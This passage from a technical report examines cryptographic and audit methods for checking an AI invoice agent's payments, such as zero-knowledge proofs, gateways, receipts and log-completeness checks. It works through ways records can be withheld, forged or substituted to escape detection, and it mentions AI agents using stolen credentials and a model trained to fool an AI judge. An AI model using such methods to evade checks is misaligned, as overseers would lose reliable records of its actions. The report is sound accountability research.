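Most of these systems keep data secret but don't guarantee a correct answer. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that all parties are semi-honest, meaning they follow the protocol but may try to learn something from what they see. Only four resist malicious parties, which may deviate from the protocol. The assumption is unclear for the other three.

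Suppose the model's correct output is account 5518, and two servers hold it as shares of 2,104 and 3,414. One server knows that the firm often pays this supplier, so it guesses the output and adds 3,524 to its share. The firm then reads 9042. The server never sees the other share, so the secrecy guarantee holds, but the result is wrong.

Protocols designed for malicious parties can prevent this by attaching a secret check value to every number. The servers hold shares of *x* and of *αx*, where *α* is a random number that none of them knows. To pass the final check, a server that adds 3,524 to *x* must also add *α* × 3,524 to the check value. Since it doesn't know *α*, it can only guess, and the check will almost certainly fail. This protection requires extra computation and communication. In protocols that tolerate all but one party being dishonest, a single party can usually still stop the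 computation, though it can't falsify the result.

Even a correct result convinces only those who trust the group. If the operator controls every server, it can invent both the shares and the check values, so the firm would have to run one of the servers or choose a party it trusts to run one.

### Payment 7 under multi-party computation

The table assumes that too few parties collude to break each protocol, and that the protocol for running the model resists malicious parties.

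| Failure | Threshold signing | Notarised web session | Model run by several parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later alteration | Detectable, because the operator can't sign a changed request alone | Detectable, because the parts shown must match the notary's statement | Undetected unless the parties keep or sign the result |
| Missing record | The second signer knows of every payment made with the key and can keep its own record | Undetected, because the operator can withhold a session | Undetected for anything done outside the computation |
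| False capture | The signed request is genuine, but it doesn't show what the bank did | Prevented for the website's reply, if the website is honest | Prevented for the model's output, but not for false inputs |
| Split view | The operator can hide a request but can't show a changed one | The operator can show readers different sessions, but can't change their contents | Undetected unless readers compare copies |
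| Substitution | Undetected | Shows which model the operator requested, if the provider is honest | Prevented if the parties agree on the model's weights beforehand |
| Faithful record of a wrong act | Prevented if the second signer checks the account | Undetected | Undetected |

If an employee of the operator made payment 7 by hand, the threshold signature would look the same, because a person can use the operator's share just as the agent can. A notarised session with the model's provider would help distinguish the two cases. If the operator can produce one for each of the other 11 payments but not for payment 7, the firm has good reason to ask who requested that payment.

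## Zero-knowledge proofs of computations and rules

When several parties share a computation, other people can rely on the result only if they trust enough of those parties. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can run the computation alone and still convince a stranger that the result is correct. The proof is a file showing that a certain program, given certain inputs, gave a certain output. Anyone can check it without repeating the computation, and it need not reveal the private inputs.

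For payment 7, the operator could try to prove that a particular model wrote the request to pay account 9042 or that the payment satisfies the firm's rules. A proof about the model has to cover billions of calculations, while a proof about the rules covers only a few comparisons.

### What the prover and the verifier do

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim about a model as

*y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*),

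where F is the program, *W* the model's weights, *x* the prompt, *r* a random seed that the operator didn't choose, and *y* the output. The operator, as prover, does the following:

1. It publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a digest that stops it from swapping them later.
2. It runs the model and keeps every intermediate value.
3. It commits to these values and expresses the computation as equations between them.
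4. It produces a proof that all the equations hold.

The verifier needs the commitment, the prompt, the seed, the output and the proof, but not the weights.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplication and addition, which are easy to write as equations. For other steps, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

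A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check an enormous sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover has committed to two rows of numbers, 3 and 5 in row 0 and 2 and 7 in row 1, and claims that all four numbers add up to 17. The row totals are 8 and 9, so the prover sends the line 8 + *X*, which gives 8 at *X* = 0 and 9 at *X* = 1. The verifier checks that these two values add up to 17, then picks a random value for *X*, say 4, where the line gives 12.

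The prover must now extend each column to an imaginary row 4. The first column goes from 3 to 2, so it reaches −1, and the second goes from 5 to 7, so it reaches 13. These add up to 12, as they should. The verifier now has a claim about two numbers instead of four. Each further round halves the count until only one number is left, which the verifier checks against the commitment. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

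If the prover claims a total of 18, it has to send a false line, such as 8 + 2*X*. This line meets the true one at a single point, so unless the verifier picks that point, the error carries into the next round and the proof eventually fails the check against the commitment. Solberg's system picks from about 2¹²⁴ numbers. In practice, the prover computes each "random" number as a digest of what it has already sent, so the proof needs no live exchange and an auditor can check it years later.

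### How long it takes to prove a model's output

zkLLM, published in 2024, was one of the first systems to prove the output of a model with billions of parameters. It took more than 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens. The table compares it with newer systems. The figures for zkLLM, DeepProve and Attestable come from Xia and colleagues, except that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM's checking time on a smaller model. Those for FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

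| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Size of one proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Under 200 kB | 2.4 seconds (7 billion parameters) |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Up to 2.9 | Not given | 1–3.7 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | Not given |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 44 | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds |
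| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use per token | 110 | 18.8 MB | 17–21 seconds |

The table isn't a ranking, because the systems make different assumptions and DeepProve ran on ordinary processors instead of a GPU. Attestable's figures come from the company's own blog, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the company hasn't published its code. Still, progress has been very fast. Infobae, citing Anthropic's report, says an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model.

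Proving remains much slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as its own serving software takes to process them, and FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times the GPU time of a common serving program. A provider would need dozens of times more hardware to prove every reply.

This matters less for the invoice agent. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If all 40 calls were that long, a day's proofs would cost about $2.60, take an hour on one GPU and fill more than 5 GB of storage. The operator could also prove only the calls that the firm disputes. Cost is therefore not the main reason the firm can't have such a proof today.

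### The proved model and the model in use

A bigger problem is that these systems prove a version of the model that few people use. Rounding makes an ordinary model hard to prove, just as it makes validators' re-runs vary, so Sable and FlashProve use exact integer arithmetic, which changes some of the output. Sable's most likely next token matched the original Qwen2.5 model's at 86.3% of positions. The loss of quality seems modest, since the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

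But the operator has to run the integer version from the start, because it usually can't prove an ordinary reply afterwards. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every position.

The firm would also need to know how much of the reply a proof covers. Solberg, whose company develops the competing Sable, says a FlashProve proof checks a single token by default. If that token came after the account number in the agent's request, the proof would not show that the model had written 9042. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and repeated proofs would eventually leak a secret model's weights.

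*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the integer version by checking random samples of the original computation and allowing for rounding. The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. With its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check may be enough to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but Song explicitly excludes small changes from the guarantee, and changing an account number takes only a few tokens.

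Song also makes clear that a proof shows the provider holds a valid computation, but not which machine ran it. If an employee made payment 7 by hand, the operator could later search for a prompt that makes the model request the same transfer, then produce a valid proof of that computation. The firm would need separate evidence that the prompt existed before the payment.

These provers are not yet ready for a large commercial model in daily use. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and Sable's longest test used 16,384, while some of the OpenAI transcripts from July ran to millions. Ticong notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services and describes the code as an unmaintained research project. In June, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) called provers of this kind early-stage infrastructure, which still seems accurate.

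### A certificate before each payment

The operator can avoid most of these costs by proving something about the payment instead of the model. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a proof to each important action, showing that the action satisfies an agreed rule. The receiver checks the proof before it acts. For the invoice agent, this would work as follows:

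1. The firm writes its rule as a formal condition and publishes a signed commitment to its supplier list.
2. A compiler turns the condition and the proposed payment into equations.
3. The operator's software produces a proof that the equations hold, if they do.
4. The bank checks the proof and refuses the payment if the check fails.

The certificate names the rule version, the action, the public data and the proof system's settings, so the operator can't reuse an approved payment's proof for a different payment. The condition can be the same one the firm would give Omega: amount ≤ 5,000 ∧ account ∈ suppliers.

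Gabbay translates such conditions into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. An equation *a* = *b* becomes (*a* − *b*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A limit becomes 0 if the number is within it and 1 if not. If the approved accounts are 3310, 5518 and 2275, the rule for a payment to account *a* becomes

*P* = *L* + (*a* − 3310)² × (*a* − 5518)² × (*a* − 2275)²,

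where *L* is 0 for amounts up to $5,000 and 1 for larger ones.

Payment 6, $1,200 to account 3310, gives *P* = 0 and gets a certificate. For payment 7, *L* is also 0, but the rest is

(5732 × 3524 × 6767)² ≈ 1.9 × 10²².

Since *P* isn't zero, the operator can't produce a valid proof without breaking the cryptography, however convincing the invoice looked to the agent.

Now suppose a fraudster had posed as a new supplier a week earlier, and the firm's staff had added account 9042 to the list. The formula then includes the factor (*a* − 9042)², which is zero for payment 7, so the product is zero, the operator gets a valid certificate, and the bank pays the fraudster.

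A certificate, like a gateway's "allow" receipt, doesn't show that the bank made the payment. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes such evidence of authorisation from evidence of execution.

Gabbay's paper is a proposal and reports no speed measurements. The firm may not need a certificate, because it could give the bank its supplier list and let the bank compare the account numbers. o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, which promotes proofs of this kind, recommends them only when somebody distrusts the operator, the data are sensitive and the work passes through several agents. If the parties can show each other everything, o1Labs considers a signature sufficient. A certificate would make most sense if the firm wanted to keep its suppliers secret from the bank.

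### Do these proofs remove the need for trust?

Before the firm can act on a cryptographic proof, it has to rely on several things besides the mathematics, though supporters often present such proofs as a replacement for trust. Solberg argues that, of all the ways to check a model's output, only a cryptographic proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone, which is a reasonable description of the mathematics.

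The rule itself may be wrong. The condition above doesn't mention a currency, so a payment of 4,800 British pounds would pass although it is worth more than $5,000. A fraudster could also split a bill for $9,600 into two invoices, each under the limit. Gabbay calls the difference between the formal rule and what people need from it the "specification gap", and accepts that mathematics can't close it. o1Labs adds that the person who approves a rule should approve the compiled version, because a plain-language summary may differ from what the software enforces. This is sound advice, but the firm's accountant probably can't read polynomial equations and would have to trust someone who can.

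A zero-knowledge proof, like an enclave, may be given false inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) calls this the source-integrity gap, and *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that invented results get a valid proof if they fit the policy. If the firm's rule also required a delivery note, the operator could supply a forged one and prove that the note had the right date and amount. For proofs about models, Ticong points out that the customer must get the model's commitment from a trusted party, though in Sable anyone can recompute the commitment if the model is open-weight.

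The software may also have faults. Proof systems calculate with remainders, so a careless equation can treat two different numbers as equal. If a system kept only the last four digits, a payment of $14,800 would look like one of $4,800 and satisfy the limit. Solberg proves that his equations avoid this error. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove the security of FlashProve's protocol. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The fast verifier has agreed with the Lean one on every test proof, though the tests could have missed a fault.

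Some systems need a trusted setup, in which somebody generates public parameters from a secret number and must then destroy that number. In one common design, a commitment to a polynomial depends only on the polynomial's value at the secret number. Someone who knows that the number is 4 could commit to 8 + *X* and later claim to have committed to 4 + 2*X*, since both equal 12 when *X* is 4. This would let them forge proofs undetected. Developers usually have many people contribute to the secret, so that it stays unknown as long as at least one of them destroys their part.

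*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested sampled proofs on models of up to 70 billion parameters and generated the proof system's setup parameters locally. This is fine for an experiment, but an operator that did the same could keep the secret used to generate them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system for the DeepSeek model that avoids this problem because it needs no trusted setup. Sable and FlashProve avoid it by using hash functions instead of secret parameters.

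A defender of these proofs can fairly reply that their remaining assumptions are fewer and much more public than those behind an operator's word. The firm's auditor and outside experts can examine the rule, the verifier's code and the parameters before the first payment. Their findings then apply to every later payment, whereas with an operator's log, the firm has to trust the operator each time. This argument works well for the calculation, but not for a forged document or a fraudulent supplier, where the firm depends on the same people as before.

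### Payment 7 with a proof

The table assumes that the proof system is sound, that a proof about the model covers the whole reply, and that the bank refuses any payment without a certificate.

| Failure | Proof of the model's output | Certificate that the payment follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Later alteration | Detectable, because a changed prompt or reply no longer fits the proof | Detectable, because a changed amount or account no longer fits the certificate |
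| Missing record | Undetected, because the operator can withhold a proof | The bank has a certificate for every payment, but other actions may leave none |
| False capture | Prevented for the model's output, but not for the prompt or a tool's results | Prevented for the requested amount and account, but not for other inputs |
| Split view | The operator can show readers proofs of different runs, but can't change their contents | Undetected if readers get different supplier lists and don't compare the commitments |
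| Substitution | Detectable if the model's commitment comes from a trusted source | Detectable for the rule, but not for the model |
| Faithful record of a wrong act | Undetected | Prevented if the payment breaks the written rule |

As with a gateway, the operator can bypass the certificate if the bank also accepts ordinary payment requests.

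## Actions that leave no record

The methods described so far all check records, so they can't help with an action that has none. To rule such actions out, the firm needs completeness, meaning a record of every relevant action and access to all the records.

### Three ways to lose a record

Completeness combines three questions, and payment 7 could fail any of them:

- Did somebody record every action? The operator's software may never have written an entry for payment 7.
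- Did somebody keep every record? An administrator may have deleted the entry the next morning.
- Did the verifier see every record? The entry may still exist, but the operator left it out of the copy it sent to the firm.

The firm sees the same log with 11 payments in each case, but the remedies differ. An outside backup can restore a deleted entry but not one that was never recorded.

"Every action" also needs a limit, because a computer performs thousands of small operations for each payment. *Auditable Agents* (2026) restricts the term to actions that matter for a policy, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and handing work to another agent. It also distinguishes coverage (whether an action appears in the record) from fidelity (whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened). An entry that says "payment made" without an account number counts towards coverage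 but wouldn't show the firm that payment 7 was wrong.

### Why valid records can be an incomplete set

A verifier can use signatures and inclusion proofs to check only the records it already has. Figuera gives the example of a log that holds twenty receipts and returns ten. All ten pass every check, and nothing in them shows that the other ten exist.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a check that reads only the log can't establish that the log is complete. The proof compares a day when an agent makes 11 payments and logs them all with a day when it makes the same 11 and a twelfth that it doesn't log. The two logs are identical, so the check has to give the same answer for both days. If it declares the log complete, it is wrong about the day with 12 payments. Hash chains and outside witnesses don't change this, because they protect only the entries that the operator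 submits.

Financial auditors already test separately whether the recorded events happened, which they call occurrence, and whether every event was recorded, which they call completeness. Zhao also points out that one genuine payment missing from the log disproves the claim that the operator logs every payment, while proving the claim requires evidence that would have exposed any missing payment.

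In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record of a coding agent called aider. They then made aider's software omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Careful reading didn't help detect the omissions either. The researchers asked two AI models whether each record was a faithful account. One model judged 7 of the 14 records with omissions to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. The other judged 8 of the 14 to be unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest records.

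Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. SWE-agent didn't carry out the rejected calls, so no completed action was missing from the record, but an investigator would not learn what the model had tried to do.

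### Gateways that hold the credentials

The strongest way to make sure that somebody records every action is to prevent unrecorded actions from succeeding. A gateway can do this for payments if it alone holds the credentials for the firm's bank account:

1. The agent sends the gateway a payment request without any credentials.
2. The gateway stores a record of the request.
3. It adds the credentials and forwards the request to the bank.
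4. It records the bank's reply.

The bank rejects requests that lack the credentials, so this arrangement gives the completeness "by construction" that Keita and Homan require.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out requirements for systems of this general kind. An AARM system must intercept each action before it takes effect, never let an action skip the policy check, and sign a receipt for every action, including those it blocks. In the gateway version, tool calls fail while the gateway is down, so an outage would delay the firm's invoices but wouldn't produce unrecorded payments.

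AARM doesn't require the gateway to hold the credentials and relies instead on the network being configured to send all tool traffic through the gateway. Errico acknowledges that the gateway doesn't cover direct web requests, database connections, local files or shell commands. AARM only recommends issuing a narrow credential for each action, so a vendor can call its product AARM-compliant without doing this. The firm should ask who holds the credentials, whatever standard the product follows.

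AARM also assumes that the gateway and the operating system and network underneath it can be trusted, but in the invoice case the operator controls all three. For such customers, Errico proposes that the agent's vendor consult the customer's own policy service before each tool call, though the customer then has to trust the vendor to do so every time.

A simpler option for payments is for the firm to keep the bank credentials and run the gateway on its own machine. It would have to keep that machine secure and running, and the gateway still wouldn't record calls that don't need the firm's credentials.

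*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component that holds an agent's credentials and writes a record whenever it signs or refuses a call. Each signed call also carries the latest digest of the component's record chain. The request for payment 8 would therefore give the bank a digest that covers the record of payment 7. If the bank keeps that digest, nobody can later delete that record without contradicting the digest.

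### Numbered records and regular signals

Numbering makes some missing records obvious. If the bank numbers its receipts for the agent and the firm receives 1 to 6 and 8 to 12, the firm knows it hasn't seen receipt 7. Sello, the receipt protocol described earlier, has no standard field for this number, but the bank could put it in the optional field.

The numbers must come from someone other than the party that might hide a record. Numbering alone doesn't reveal records missing from the end. If the firm receives only receipts 1 to 6, it can't tell that there were 12 unless the bank also signs a daily total. Either way, the firm has to trust the bank to count correctly.

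Keita and Homan use a similar count for research experiments. Their software reports every run to an outside service when the run ends, even if it failed, so the final record includes the total number of runs and the number the researcher kept. An operator could report its agent's sessions this way. The operator then couldn't drop the session with payment 7 without changing the count, but a session run outside the recorder would still go uncounted.

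A recorder can also send a signed signal, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals to someone outside the operator's control. *Agent Authenticator* uses one so that an administrator who stops the recorder leaves a provable gap. Suppose the signal arrives every minute but stops between 10:08 and 10:14, and the bank's records put payment 7 at 10:10. The firm then knows that the payment took place while the signal was missing, but not why it was missing, since a restart or a network fault would leave the same gap. An unbroken signal shows only that the recorder was running, and some actions may not have passed through it.

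Figuera sketches a version in which selected services send receipts every few seconds, even if the agent hasn't called them. He suggests that missing receipts would be positive evidence of suppression. That claim is too strong, because an ordinary outage would look the same. The receipts would also have to go directly to the firm, since the operator could otherwise block them, and the firm would learn nothing from them about calls to services outside the group.

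### Finding every receipt in a log

Even if the bank has published a receipt for payment 7, the firm may not find it. Figuera lists three causes: the log's keeper leaves the receipt out of its answer, the log's search index doesn't include it, or the firm searches the wrong log. The second is a practical problem for Sello, because Rekor, the public log it uses, may need extra software to support searches by token hash.

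He also describes three remedies, each with its own assumption:

- Signed answers. The log signs a statement that its answer includes every matching receipt up to a certain log size. The firm still relies on the log's honesty, but a lie would be risky. If the bank later showed that the log of that size also contained another matching receipt, the signed answer would prove the deception.
- A full search. The firm downloads the whole log and searches it. By recomputing the root and comparing it with the one that the witnesses signed, it can confirm that it has every entry. This removes the need to trust the log's keeper, but not the witnesses. At 467 bytes per receipt, a log of 100 million receipts would take up about 47 gigabytes.
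- Several logs. The bank publishes each receipt in, say, three logs, and the firm searches all of them. At least one log must be honest, and the bank must really publish in all three.

These remedies only help the firm see every published receipt. If the bank never issued a receipt for payment 7, even an honestly run log won't contain one.

### Comparing the operator's log with the receipts

The best way to check whether a record is complete is usually to compare it with a second record from an independent party. Suppose the operator gives the firm a log of the invoice day that lists 39 calls, 11 of them payments. The bank holds 12 receipts, and 19 of the other calls went to services that also issue receipts. The firm hashes each request in the log and looks for the same hash among the receipts.

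| Type of call | Entries in the operator's log | Receipts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 11 | 12 | Payment 7 has a receipt but no log entry |
| Other calls to services that issue receipts | 19 | 19 | Every entry has a matching receipt |
| All other calls | 9 | 0 | Only the operator's log supports these entries |
| Total | 39 | 31 | 30 matches, 1 receipt without an entry and 9 entries without a receipt |

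The firm therefore knows of 40 calls and can cross-check 31 of them. The log covers 39 of the 40, or 97.5%, but the missing call is the only payment that broke a rule.

The bank's receipt proves that the log is incomplete, but it doesn't show why. Zhao describes a similar case in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao advises leaving the question undecided and naming the record that would settle it, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected.

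The same explanations are possible for payment 7. An outside witness could narrow them down if it had recorded the number of log entries that evening. If the number was 40, somebody has since deleted the entry or is withholding it. If it was 39, the entry was already missing by then, and the operator's software may never have written it.

The firm can also check whether each logged call to a service that issues receipts has a matching receipt. If one is missing, the operator might have invented the call or the service might have failed to publish the receipt, so the firm should ask the service before accusing anyone.

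The firm has only the operator's log for the other nine calls, and it can't be sure there weren't more. If the agent had made a tenth such call and the log omitted it, every number in the table would be the same, so the total of 40 is a minimum.

Dai and colleagues measured how well such a comparison works. They separately recorded everything that passed between each agent's software and its model, along with the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They then checked this record and the agent's own record against each other. In a test on 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, they found 29 of the 30 omissions they had planted and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records.

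This result depends on an honest operator, because the operator keeps the separate record. The researchers therefore also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls and found that they matched exactly. Such copies could help the firm with the nine unsupported calls, since they would show which tool calls the model had requested. But the provider might not keep them for long, or might refuse to release them without the operator's permission, and they don't show what the operator's software did with each request.

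### Actions inside the agent's own machine

If one of the nine calls deleted an invoice file on the operator's machine, no outside service received the call, so nobody independent can issue a receipt. *Agent Authenticator* accepts reports of such actions from the agent's own software but labels them as self-reported, so readers at least know that nobody else confirmed them.

A monitor in the operating system can record these actions without relying on the agent's software. Errico considers this the hardest kind of monitoring to bypass, but it records only low-level events. It can show that a program deleted a file or connected to a bank, but not which account number an encrypted request contained. Without an enclave, the operator also controls the monitor.

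The firm can sometimes infer an unrecorded action from its result. If it has a dated list of the invoice files and one is now missing, it knows that somebody removed the file after that date. The list doesn't show who did it, or whether anyone added and then removed other files in the meantime.

### Messages between agents

One agent might read invoices and tell another which accounts to pay. If the same operator runs both agents, the message never leaves the operator's systems, as was the case for messages on the board that OpenAI's agents used in July.

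To cover several agents, Keita and Homan name the responsible agent in each entry and record which agent started which. A verifier can then reconstruct the whole group and detect a later attempt to blame a different agent. This works only for agents and messages that the recorder covers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents is responsible for keeping their records consistent across organisations. In the invoice case that is the operator, so the firm gains no independent evidence. If two separate companies run the agents, each can keep its own copy of the messages and the firm can compare them. But Errico lists keeping records consistent across agents as an unsolved problem.

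If the payment request names account 9042 and that number appears in none of the logged invoices, messages or tool results, the log is probably missing an input. The model could also have made the number up, so the unexplained number is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a hidden message.

### Credentials that nobody issued to the agent

If the firm searches for Sello receipts by the agent's token, it won't find calls the agent made with somebody else's credentials, even if the service recorded them properly. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in the Hugging Face attack.

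The firm can avoid the problem for its own bank account by checking every outgoing payment, whichever credentials authorised it. A payment that matches neither the agent's receipts nor the staff's records needs an explanation.

The firm has no such overview of other companies' systems. A company that finds an intruder can't warn the firm if it doesn't know whose agent it was, and Hugging Face didn't know at first. So even a complete set of receipts for the agent's own token doesn't show that the agent stayed out of systems it had no permission to use.

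## One payment under each model and under combinations

The first table applies the six tests to payment 7, the $4,800 transfer to account 9042. It assumes the operator may be dishonest but the other parties listed in the second table are honest. "Partly" means a method covers only some records or needs a further condition. "Rule only" means a method can stop a payment only if the payment breaks a written rule.

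| Method | Later alteration | Missing record | False capture | Split view | Substitution | Wrong act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's log | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Log with outside witnesses | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Receipt from the operator's gateway | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Receipt from the bank | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Validators re-run the model | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
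| Validators judge the payment | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Enclave that applies the rules | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Rule only |
| Threshold signature | Yes | Payments only | Partly | Partly | No | Rule only |
| Notarised web session | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Model run by several parties | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Proof of the model's output | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
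| Certificate for the rule | Yes | Payments only | Partly | Partly | Partly | Rule only |

| Method | Who must be honest | Cost | Delay | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's log | Operator and agent | Very low | None | Reader sees the log |
| Log with outside witnesses | Operator when it records, enough witnesses | Very low | Almost none | Witnesses see digests |
| Receipt from the operator's gateway | Operator | Very low | Milliseconds | Reader sees mostly digests |
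| Receipt from the bank | Bank, key registry, token issuer, enough witnesses | Low | Under a millisecond, plus the network | Public can count the calls |
| Validators re-run the model | Enough validators | One model run per validator | Seconds to days | Validators see the prompt |
| Validators judge the payment | Enough validators, source of the evidence | One fee per validator | Until the vote ends | Validators see the invoice and rules |
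| Enclave that applies the rules | Chip maker, program's author, host of the machine | Low to moderate | Under a second | Verifier sees the program's digest |
| Threshold signature | Enough signers | Low | About a second | Signers see the payment |
| Notarised web session | Website, and either the agent's side or the notary | Moderate | Seconds | Reader sees chosen parts |
| Model run by several parties | Enough of the parties | Very high | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing |
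| Proof of the model's output | Whoever supplies the inputs | About 6 cents for a long call | About 90 seconds for a long call | Verifier sees the prompt and reply |
| Certificate for the rule | Author of the rule, keeper of the supplier list | Not measured | Not measured | Bank sees the payment but not the list |

Most of the costs and delays come from prototypes, so they are only rough guides.

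### Results that may look surprising

None of these methods detects every wrong act. If a forged invoice deceives the agent, the records of what the agent did next can all be accurate. To discover the forgery, someone needs information that the forger doesn't control, such as what the supplier says when called at a phone number the firm already had.

The three "rule only" methods stop payment 7 because account 9042 isn't on the supplier list. They would also stop a payment to an honest supplier that had just changed banks, and they would pay an approved supplier's invoice for goods it never delivered.

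The receipt from the operator's gateway does no better than an ordinary log, because the operator holds the signing key.

A proof of the model's output has the strongest mathematical backing, but the operator can pay without producing one, so proofs don't reveal a payment missing from the record. A threshold signature can reveal the omission because the bank won't move the money without it, although it shows nothing about the model.

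### Certain, fast and cheap at the same time

Some researchers claim that a check of a model's output can't be certain, fast and cheap at once. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, call this the "verifiability trilemma". They say that current decentralised AI systems can have only two of the following:

- cryptographic certainty that the promised model gave the answer;
- a final answer in under a second;
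- checking costs that are negligible compared with the cost of running the model.

The paper supports this by reviewing existing approaches. Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow, and systems that allow challenges make the user wait, typically for seven days. A small AI judge that scores the quality of each answer is fast and cheap, but it doesn't show which model answered. The paper demonstrates this with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to score well with such a judge. It scored 0.89, almost the same as the 0.91 of a 70-billion-parameter model, while human ratings were 0.52 and 0.88 respectively. This is a good reason to distrust that kind of judge, but it doesn't show that every possible method must involve a trade-off.

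*AZR* (Virani, 2026, University of Colorado) presents a similar claim as a theorem. It states that no single mechanism provides all six of integrity, model secrecy, input secrecy, speed, low cost and availability for all models and workloads. The proof takes three known mechanisms (zero-knowledge proofs, challenges and enclaves) and names requirements that each one fails. A true impossibility theorem would also have to rule out mechanisms not yet invented. Virani accepts this and writes that the theorem is "not a simple impossibility result".

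The proof also relies on outdated proving times. Virani extrapolates that proving one answer from a model with 7 billion parameters takes four hours, but the paper's own scaling formula would give almost 20. Sable can prove a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters in about a minute and a half. That is still far more than a second, so the trade-off remains, but it is much less severe than either paper suggests.

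The claim is therefore best read as a judgement about present technology, and it also depends on how much certainty the user wants. Statistical checks such as DiFR give strong evidence with little overhead, but not cryptographic certainty. *VeriLLM* (2025) also claims secure checking with little overhead, although its results have to wait for a blockchain and its privacy is limited.

The trade-off also applies only to checking a model, since looking up an account number in the firm's supplier list gives a certain answer immediately and at almost no cost.

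### Apple's public log of permitted programs

Some of the gaps in the first table can be filled by combining methods. The largest working example is probably Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It combines attested hardware with a transparency log, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains:

1. Apple enters the measurement of every program that its servers may run in a public, append-only log.
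2. Each server attests to the software it has loaded.
3. The user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose measurements are in the log can read it.

Apple can still approve a bad program, but the log stops it from doing so secretly for a single customer. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, so researchers may have to wait to examine a new program. Somebody also has to examine it, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers tools and rewards for doing so.

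In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it doesn't own the machines. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system. It also requires the attestation of any component that could leak users' data to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so that breaking one vendor's hardware isn't enough to defeat the attestation. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during a preview last summer.

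People still have to be honest. An outside observer monitors the inspection of Apple's own servers, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over how it sets up the system, according to the company's *SOC 3* (2026). InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes a systems architect, Jonathan Sandhu, who raises the still-open question of what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it couldn't make of Apple.

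This design would be little help in a dispute over payment 7. Apple built it for privacy, so the servers delete the user's data after each response and have no general-purpose logging. The design can show which programs were allowed to handle a request, but not what happened to that request. A payment service could copy the public log of programs, but it would also have to keep a signed record of each payment and accept the loss of privacy.

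### Enclave results that stand unless challenged

Optimistic TEE-Rollups, which Chan and colleagues propose as a way out of their trilemma, combines enclaves with challenges. An enclave runs the model and signs the result, which the user can accept provisionally after about half a second. The result then stays open to challenge, and some results, chosen at random, also need a zero-knowledge proof.

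Chan and colleagues report a cost of $0.07 per query and an average delay of 0.8 seconds, with random checks set at 1%. All their performance figures come from simulations, and they don't fit together well:

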